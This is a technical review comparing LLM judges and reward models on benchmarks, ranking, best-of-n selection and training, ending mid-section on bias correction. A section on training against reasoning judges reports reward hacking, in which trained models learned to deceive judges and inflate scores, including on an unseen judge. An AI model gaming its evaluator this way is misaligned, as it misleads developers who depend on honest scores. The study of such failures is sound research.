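On a French collection of votes, the two Qwen judges' score gaps barely predicted which response people preferred. Their fitted β fell to 0.13 and 0.14, so even with a 2-point gap, the higher-scored response had only about a 57% chance of being the one people preferred. Their ECEs were 10 and 8 points, while the other five judges tested on French kept an ECE between 2.9 and 6.3 points after a new fit. Qwen3-32B also changed its preferred response on 46.8% of the French pairs when the order changed. A developer can count these flips without any human votes, and a rate that high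 is a good reason to choose another judge. A low rate isn't enough to trust the scores, though, since Qwen3.5-27B flipped less often and its score gaps were still poor predictors of human preference.

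## Which picks the better response more often, a judge or a reward model?

It depends mostly on the task and on whether the judge reasons before it answers. In 2024, small reward models usually matched or beat much larger prompted judges. Reasoning judges have since overtaken reward models on mathematics and logic. In 2025, the best reward models were still ahead on safety and on detecting off-topic responses.

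### RewardBench, 2024

The best reward model on RewardBench was ArmoRM, which scored 89.0 overall. The best prompted judge with open weights (a model anyone can download and run) was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 75.4. ArmoRM was built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so training on preferences let it beat a model from the same family almost nine times its size.

ArmoRM and the judge scored about the same on easy chat pairs, at 96.9% and 97.6%. ArmoRM's lead came from the harder sections, with 97.3% against 78.5% on reasoning, 92.2% against 69.2% on safety, and 76.8% against 58.9% on Chat Hard.

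Closed models came much closer to ArmoRM than Llama did. On the four sections that all of them completed, ArmoRM averaged 90.8, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.1 and GPT-4 86.0. Some of ArmoRM's lead on reasoning may come from training data that overlaps with the mathematics pairs. RewardBench is therefore good evidence that preference training makes a small model a much better evaluator, but weaker evidence that reward models beat judges in general.

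### JudgeBench, 2024

Each JudgeBench pair contains one objectively correct response and one incorrect response. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two prompts. With the simple one, GPT-4o only had to pick the better response. With the other, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it had to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. All the other judges below used the Arena-Hard prompt.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
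|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Best reward model (Skywork, 27B) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Lowest-scoring reward models | 56.5–63.0% | 53.1–61.2% | 64.3–71.4% | 50.0–54.8% | 59.4% |

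GPT-4o's 51% is somewhat better than guessing, because the benchmark counts a judge as wrong when its choice changes with the order of the responses. The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, and this rule can't lower their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the best of them despite the rule, so it was probably the better evaluator.

o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, beat the best reward model by 16.6 points at high reasoning effort. The scoring rule can't explain this lead, because it puts o3-mini at a disadvantage. o3-mini scored 76.6% at medium effort and 70.6% at low effort, still higher than every reward model tested.

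The gap is widest on coding, though that result covers only 42 pairs. o3-mini got all 42 right, and four of the five reward models got exactly half right.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations, 2024

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made the comparison more even in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses questions with checkable answers from five existing tests. Four language models each answered every question 32 times, and the researchers drew pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, which was not prompted to make mistakes. Each judge saw a pair only once, in random order, so the benchmark did not count how often verdicts changed when the order was reversed, and any evaluator would score 50% by guessing.

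| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Precise instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| OffsetBias 8B (reward model) | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5, Alpaca prompt | 66% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

The best judge, Claude, and the best reward model, Athene, were practically tied overall. Claude did better on knowledge, mathematics and science, while Athene did better on code and following precise instructions.

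The prompt mattered more than the choice between a judge and a reward model. With the Alpaca prompt, Claude's mean accuracy fell by nine points and its mathematics accuracy fell by 23. A developer who tried only that prompt would have concluded that reward models were far better.

Response length may explain part of the coding scores. The benchmark includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably always prefers the longer response, and it was right on only 31% of the coding pairs. If it does, always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time, as often as Athene. The reward models may have been better than the judges at finding bugs, or just less biased toward long programs. OffsetBias, the best reward model on code, was trained on data meant to reduce such biases.

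The benchmark also has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, covering 20 models and more than 121 languages. These votes are much harder to predict than RewardBench's labels. When Malik and colleagues later tested 17 of their own reward models on both sets, the 14 that had trained successfully scored 76 to 89 on RewardBench but only 59.5 to 63.5 on the human votes. Disagreement between voters probably accounts for much of the difference, since no evaluator can agree with two voters who prefer opposite responses.

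### RewardBench 2, 2025

In most of RewardBench 2, a model must pick the one correct response out of four. The table compares the best reward model with two of the strongest prompted judges.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
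| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The reward model scored 4.6 points higher overall but 12.2 points lower than Gemini on mathematics. Its biggest lead over Gemini was on Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response discusses the bombings' effect on the environment. The reward model's 4.4-point lead on precise instructions is less certain, because that domain has only 160 prompts and the lead amounts to seven of them.

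Each judge had a slight advantage because it was scored with the better of two prompts, but the judges' factuality scores may still understate what they can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped make the labels by picking the most accurate response in each set, so its picks matched every label that the researchers kept. As an ordinary judge on the same sets, it scored only 73.3. It presumably gave some weight to other qualities, or wasn't consistent. Either way, a judge can do worse when asked for the best response than when asked a more specific question.

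### Long-form RewardBench, 2026

Most benchmarks use responses of a few hundred tokens. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 evaluators on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. The evaluator picks the best of four responses in four of the five sections, and the better of two in the fifth, reasoning.

| | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
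|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B (reward model) | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do better overall, but the top reward model's lead over GPT-4.1 is only 0.3 points, and all of it comes from question answering. GPT-4.1 is well ahead in two of the other four sections and within half a point in the remaining two. Apart from the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, no evaluator in the published results scored above 61.1 on question answering, so something about that section may suit those two in particular. (The overall score may also contain an error.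 Weighting the sections by size reproduces the published averages for the judges, but gives 75.5 for the Skywork model.)

It is fairer to say that the best judge and the best reward model tied. That is still impressive for the reward model, which has only 3 billion parameters.

The reasoning result is clearer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2, while the reward models scored between 65.3 and 78.7. Writing out a verdict isn't enough to get this advantage, because GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained to reason at length, did no better than the best reward model.

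GPT-4o labeled the other four sections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the labels. Providing the labels doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o much as a judge, because its overall score of 60.9 was the lowest in the published results. The judges' scores also depend heavily on the format. When GPT-4.1 rated each response separately instead of choosing among them, its score fell from 74.6 to 53.1, largely because it often gave several responses the same rating and any tie with the best response counted as an error.

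In another experiment, the researchers inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of a response and harmless ones into another. GPT-4o became worse at telling the copies apart as the responses grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and it most often missed errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was less affected by length, but it caught errors near the end more often than errors near the beginning.

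### The judges of 2026

Reward models no longer lead language-model judges on JudgeBench. The best reward model tested there in 2024 scored 64.3%, well ahead of GPT-4o. In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Subramanian measured 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Some of the rise reflects a change of method, since Norman and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o is also ten points above Tan and colleagues', but that is far too little to explain a gap of about 30 points. Newer reward models may have improved too, but they would need a similar gain to match these judges.

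The question is still open on RewardBench 2 and Long-form RewardBench. The judges in both published comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than five points behind on RewardBench 2. A newer judge could plausibly close that gap.

A reversal seems less likely where the labels record people's tastes. Judges' agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench has barely changed since GPT-4. In Chi and colleagues' study of web applications, a reward model trained on the site's earlier votes still did slightly better than the best judge.

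### What preference training adds

Preference data teaches a model which response people want when several would be reasonable. In safety, for example, an evaluator may rate a fluent, helpful answer to a dangerous request above a refusal unless it has learned to prefer the refusal.

What a reward model learns depends on its training data. On pairs where the better response refuses a dangerous request, ArmoRM chose the refusal 93% of the time. UltraRM-13B, which Lambert and colleagues describe as focused on helpfulness, did so only 18% of the time. On harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, UltraRM-13B chose the response that answers them 94.8% of the time. With a prompted judge, a developer can partly substitute for training data by writing the policy on refusals into the prompt.

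Malik and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained reward models from the same starting model on different data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got a Focus score of 92.3 when trained on the Skywork collection and 76.2 when trained on the Tulu collection. The starting model also matters. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B did especially well in mathematics, one of Qwen's strengths, and outscored some reward models ten times their size.

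### What reasoning adds

A reward model scores a response without first working through the problem step by step, so it has to recognize a wrong answer from patterns it has learned. Huang and colleagues argue that this limits reward models to about 70% on long mathematical solutions, but the limit can't be strict, because the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 78.7%.

A reasoning judge can solve the problem and compare the responses with its own solution. This should help most when the judge can solve the problem correctly. To test this, Tan and colleagues gave the judges the JudgeBench questions without any responses. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

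Judging and solving accuracy match much less closely within each subject. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions, perhaps because a mistake in a written solution is easier to spot than to avoid. In coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Having written a correct program is of limited help in checking someone else's, which requires following an unfamiliar approach and finding a fault that may show up only on unusual inputs.

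### The same data in both designs

Comparisons between released judges and reward models don't isolate the effect of design, because the models can also differ in size and in the quality of their training data. Wang and colleagues removed much of this problem in their work on GRAM by training a reward model and a generative reward model from the same Llama models, on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The generative model read both responses and output "A" or "B", with no reasoning.

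| | Held-out pairs from the same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative reward model, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Reward model, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative reward model, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The reward model was slightly better on familiar data. A gap of 2.5 points could be chance with only 1,000 test pairs, but the reward model was ahead at both model sizes. The generative model was about six points better on RewardBench, which was new to both models. It also did better on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

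Wang and colleagues think that reducing a capable language model to a single score makes it easier to overfit the training data. But the generative model had other advantages. It could compare the two responses directly, and it judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The experiment shows that the generative procedure as a whole generalized better, but not which part of it was responsible.

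GRAM adds a step before preference training in which the model learns to write two responses to each prompt without being told which is better. With this step and label smoothing, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 70.4% on the familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench. GPT-4, which had no preference training for this task, scored slightly higher on RewardBench, at 86.0%.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for length. They trained both designs on preference pairs sorted by response length, then tested them on long responses. The reward models did about equally well whatever length they had trained on, while the generative models did better after training on longer responses. So a generative model may perform better on new kinds of task but need training examples similar in length to the responses it will judge.

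### Trained judges that reason

A generative reward model combines the main strengths of judges and reward models. It learns from preference labels, sees both responses, and can reason through the answer before giving its verdict.

Raj and colleagues trained such a judge from Gemma 4, an open Google model, on about 263,000 examples. During reinforcement learning, the judge earned 4 points for choosing the right response, lost points for badly calibrated scores, and lost 8 if software couldn't read its verdict. Here is how it compared with a generative reward model about nine times its size.

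| | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, mathematics | JudgeBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues' judge, 26B | 90.8 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron, 235B | 87.3 | 77.4 | 96.9 | 87.4 |

The smaller judge gained most on the hard pairs, in which the correct response has the plainer style. The larger one stayed ahead in mathematics. Both scored far above the 64.3% that the best reward model reached on JudgeBench two years earlier, though these figures cover only part of the benchmark and both judges are built on much newer language models.

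Training a model to judge responses doesn't guarantee that it will judge them well. On JudgeBench, Skywork's training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70B version from 52.3% to 57.4%, but several older trained judges scored below 40%. Trained judges can also overfit to one format. When Huang and colleagues asked Skywork's 8B judge to choose among four responses instead of two, 68.8% of its outputs were invalid. General-purpose models can usually handle such a change.

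### Cost per comparison

Reward models need much less compute than judges. Malik and colleagues report that a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes to score RewardBench 2 on H100 graphics processors. The benchmark contains more than 7,000 responses, so the model takes roughly 0.07 seconds per response, or 0.14 seconds per pair. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes, or half a second per pair.

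A reasoning judge writes its reasoning one token at a time, and Raj and colleagues' judge sometimes needed more than 4,096 tokens to reach a verdict. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of responses, reaching 120 for 16 responses. Raj and colleagues avoided most of those comparisons by arranging the responses in a ring and comparing each one only with its neighbors, which takes 16 calls.

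## Does accuracy on pairs carry over to ranking, selection and training?

Accuracy on pairs carries over only partly to ranking, selection and training. An evaluator that is often wrong about individual pairs can still rank systems well, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Errors can't cancel out this way when the evaluator picks the best response to a single prompt. In training, a model learns to write whatever the evaluator scores highly, so even rare errors can come to matter a great deal.

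### How errors affect a ranking

Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 55 of every 100 prompts, and a judge is right on 70% of pairs, whichever system wrote the better response. The judge picks X on 70% of the 55 prompts where X is better and on 30% of the other 45, for a total of 52. Over 100 prompts, chance could easily reverse this smaller lead, but over 2,500 prompts the judge has about a 98% chance of ranking X first.

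Another judge is right on 90% of pairs, but all its errors favor Y. It picks X on 45 out of 100 prompts, so it wrongly ranks Y above X. Adding prompts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* presents the results of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which measured how often each evaluator agreed with human votes on pairs of responses and also used its picks to rank the 20 models that wrote them. On hard prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all 29 evaluators, at 56.6%, but it put only 8% of model pairs in the wrong order. GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 67.7%, put 7% in the wrong order. A baseline that seems to always choose the longer response was more accurate than the Skywork model, at 59.8%, but it put 35% of model pairs in the wrong order, presumably because its errors all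 favored wordy models.

(Researchers usually report rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when half the pairs are in the wrong order. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau) / 2.)

### JuStRank

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared judges and reward models as rankers on a larger scale. Eight reward models and ten LLM judges scored responses from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. The study compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, which covered 59 of the systems.

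Each LLM judge rated responses in four formats. It gave a score from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answered yes or no to whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or compared the response with one from an older version of GPT-4.

The best LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, and the best reward model, the 8-billion-parameter URM, reached 0.82. The two are effectively tied, especially since each LLM's result is its best across four formats, while each reward model had only one. The table gives some of the results from combining the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The last column, α, measures how much an evaluator exaggerates the gaps between systems.

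| Evaluator | Format | System pairs in the wrong order | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM, 8B | Reward model | 9% | 1.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Reward model | 12% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Five labels | 9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with GPT-4 | 10% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | Five labels | 11% | 5.5 |
| Mistral Large | Five labels | 9% | 5.5 |
| Mistral Large | Yes or no | 32% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes or no | 13% | 0.6 |

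The format mattered almost as much as the choice of LLM. Mistral Large was one of the best rankers with five labels and the worst with yes-or-no questions. Comparing each response with GPT-4's worked less well on average than scoring it from 0 to 100 or giving it a label, though GPT-4o was an exception. This is only weak evidence against pairwise comparison, because every system faced the same opponent. If several strong systems nearly always beat that opponent, their win rates will be hard to tell apart.

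Higher accuracy on RewardBench didn't always mean better ranking. Gera and colleagues note that some developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on RewardBench, so the difference between judging pairs and ranking may not fully explain the mismatch.

### Decisive judges

The researchers also compared each evaluator's win rates with people's for 968 pairs of systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness. They measure it by fitting a curve that turns the human win rate into the evaluator's:

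evaluator's win rate = F(human win rate; α, α)

Here F is the cumulative beta distribution, a standard curve running from 0 to 1. If α is 1, the win rate doesn't change. A larger α moves it towards 0% or 100%, and a smaller α moves it towards 50%.

For whole values of α, the curve also gives the chance that a majority of 2α − 1 people prefer the system's response, if each prefers it with a probability equal to the human win rate. An α of 2 corresponds to a vote among three people, which turns a win rate of 60% into 65% and one of 80% into 90%. An α of 5 corresponds to a vote among nine, which turns the same rates into 73% and 98%. As α grows without bound, the curve approaches that of a judge that always sides with the majority, which turns 60% into 100%.

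Some of a judge's decisiveness may therefore come from applying one standard throughout, whereas people's tastes vary. Judges may also rely on shortcuts that identify strong systems. The researchers couldn't determine how much each contributes, although the large differences between judges suggest that people's varied tastes aren't the whole explanation.

Decisiveness mostly helps with ranking, since wider gaps between systems take fewer prompts to detect. More decisive evaluators also tended to produce better rankings (a correlation of 0.55). But the same two systems can look close with one evaluator and far apart with another, because decisiveness (α) was between 1.4 and 2.5 for the reward models and around 5 for the strongest judges using five labels.

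Bias for or against particular systems is more harmful. Gera and colleagues found that, after allowing for decisiveness, evaluators whose errors varied more from system to system produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Most evaluators shared some of these biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, although people did not, and evaluators gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38, while people ranked it 27th.

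The human votes came from different prompts. The researchers chose votes with similar prompts, but some of the disagreement could still reflect the difference in prompts.

### Rankings by accuracy

Remeli and Hardt checked their rankings against correct answers instead of human votes. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, pick the better answer in each pair. They didn't give the judge the correct answers. On four of the benchmarks, the judge's ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy.

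This is surprisingly good, because in about 58% of the pairs both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Even when the researchers used only those pairs, just 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order. More accurate models still tended to win, partly because they were less likely to keep repeating themselves after answering. On a school mathematics benchmark, using only pairs with one correct answer cut the errors from 7.4% to 3.4%.

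The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, asks for obscure facts, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of its questions. Its comparisons still put just 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% when it marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A judge that can't answer a question may still detect which of two answers looks less reliable. But marking answers one at a time worked about as well for o3, which could answer far more of the questions, and better for Gemma 3 27B, a weak judge.

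The researchers removed models whose accuracies were within one point of each other. This makes the remaining models easier to rank, though the researchers report that the effect was limited. They didn't test models trained to win comparisons. Even an accurate ranking doesn't show whether all the models are poor at the task.

### Selecting one response

In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the evaluator rates highest. Errors on different prompts can't cancel out, because each user receives only the response picked for them.

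In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg tested this with four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. All four came from large Llama models, so they were often similar in quality. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and every response also had a reference score from 0 to 1. The main measure was how much of the possible gain over a random choice the judge captured:

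share of possible gain = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. Suppose the four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick scores 0.74 on average, and the best response scores 0.16 higher. A judge that picks the second-best response, at 0.70, does slightly worse than random.

GPT-5's picks captured only 21% of the possible gain, even though its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

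Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Suppose the responses to an easy prompt all have reference scores of about 0.9, and the responses to a hard one all have scores of about 0.4. A judge that gives every response to the easy prompt 90 and every response to the hard one 40 will correlate almost perfectly with the reference scores, yet it can't choose between two responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

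This lower correlation is a much better guide to selection. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, have no ties, and have a correlation of ρ within a prompt. A response that the judge scores s points above average will be ρ × s points above average on the reference scale. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore captures a share ρ of the possible gain. Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and their results were all within six points of this rule.

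| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The rule is less accurate elsewhere. Within-prompt correlations of 0.62 to 0.63 went with 87% of the possible gain on questions from RewardBench 2 but only 50% on the HelpSteer2 dataset. The table also shows that judges can do much better than GPT-5's 21%.

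Adding weak responses to a test can hide a judge's difficulty in choosing among good ones. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the good responses.

### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. Ties were broken at random. When the scores differed, the better response had the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers accuracy to 55.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

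Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare responses directly on 7,000 pairs that it had also scored separately.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of possible gain, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On the pairs where GPT-5's separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell which response was better, but its separate scores were too coarse to show it. (The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would for close pairs alone.)

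Separate scoring did better than direct comparison in a small follow-up by Landesberg, in which judges compared all six possible pairs among four responses per prompt. GPT-4.1 mini captured 12% of the possible gain with direct comparison and 26% with separate scores, while GPT-5 captured 69% and 80%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80% with separate scores is also far above its 21% in the main study, so the two tests must differ in some important way. Before choosing a format, a developer should test both on the number of responses the judge will choose from.

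Another reason for caution is that the reference scores appear to come from the dataset that Landesberg and Narayan used in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. If so, the main study measures how well GPT-5's quick scores match its own more trusted ones, and using human preferences as the reference could give different results. The point about differences between prompts doesn't depend on who assigned the labels.

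Reward models rarely give tied scores, but their picks can get worse when they have more responses to choose from. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick from up to 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. On programming questions, many reward models' picks became worse once the set grew beyond a certain size. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

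### Predicting the results of training

Training on an evaluator's preferences is expensive, so developers want to know in advance which evaluator will produce the best model. Frick and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts this. For each of nine reward models, they had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, used the reward model to select chosen and rejected responses, and trained a copy of Llama on them with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

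In the table, accuracy and ranking come from the benchmark's hard prompts. The last column is an Elo-style score from the human votes, with a margin of error of about nine points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Model pairs in the wrong order | Llama's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 66.6% | 9% | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 64.6% | 11% | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 62.1% | 22% | 1204 |
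| OffsetBias, 8B | 59.1% | 24% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 12% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 62.4% | 14% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B | 56.6% | 8% | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 61.0% | 22% | 1173 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 59.3% | 16% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models gave no improvement. The best gained only 38 points, which means people would prefer the trained model to the original about 55% of the time.

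Pairwise accuracy predicted these results best. Its correlation with the final score is 0.71 in the table, while the correlation for ranking quality is close to zero. The Skywork Gemma model ranked models better than any other reward model in the table did, yet training on its choices didn't help. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that cancel out in a ranking still end up in the training data.

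The prediction improved when the researchers looked at each reward model's worst categories, with correlations of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. But the researchers had tried many metrics, and with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. RewardBench scores were worse predictors, and their correlation was negative among the top models.

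Malik and colleagues found an even looser connection when they trained with PPO instead of DPO. Reward models with poor scores on RewardBench 2 tended to give poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models. Compatibility with the training setup mattered more, and results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts. A developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard could therefore get a worse result than with a lower-scoring one that shares a base model with the model being trained.

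Some errors also matter less than others. If a reward model misorders two bad responses but scores both far below a good one, training may still improve the model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does to training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly.

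Accuracy can also change during training, because the model being trained starts writing responses unlike those in the test. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this on a toy problem where the true reward is known. The reward model was accurate at first but became less accurate as behavior changed during training, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model around the new behavior let progress continue.

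### Training against a reasoning judge

Liu and colleagues studied whether judges that reason are safer to train against. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. They then used each small judge to train three language models with reinforcement learning, and had the reference judge score the results. The table shows how closely some of the small judges matched the reference judge before the reinforcement learning, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

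| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained first on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
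| 8B, reasoning, trained first on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

With all five judges, the models in training eventually earned near-maximum scores from the small judge. With the first three, the reference judge's scores fell as the small judge's scores kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

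Agreement measured beforehand didn't predict which judges would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to it, and the one with the lowest did not. The researchers saw the same contrast with judges that compared pairs. A judge without reasoning matched the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs and still led to severe reward hacking, while one with reasoning matched it on 94.8% and didn't.

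The good scores were misleading, however. When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against a reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. Adding specific warnings to the reference judge's prompt didn't solve the problem.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this small model's outputs over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. Another copy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with o3's 86.8%.

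A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge so closely that they copied its weaknesses. A model that learned to get undeserved high scores from a reasoning judge could then get them from the reference judge too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges produce models people would prefer. Developers who train against a judge need to check the result with people or with tests that have known answers, because a different LLM judge may overrate the same outputs.

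## How can judge scores be corrected and made comparable?

The win rate a judge gives a system is usually a biased estimate of how often people prefer that system. A developer can correct the bias with a few hundred human labels, but the corrected estimate is less precise, sometimes so much so that the human labels alone would have been more useful. The correction can also fail badly when a developer measures it on one system and applies it to another.

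*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more verdicts from the same judge narrows the uncertainty interval around a biased estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y. Its sensitivity is the share of pairs on which it picks X when people prefer X. Its specificity is the share on which it picks Y when people prefer Y. (The terms come from medical testing, where they describe how often a test is right about sick people and about healthy people.) X's observed win rate combines the wins that the judge recognizes with the wins that it takes from Y by mistake:

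observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

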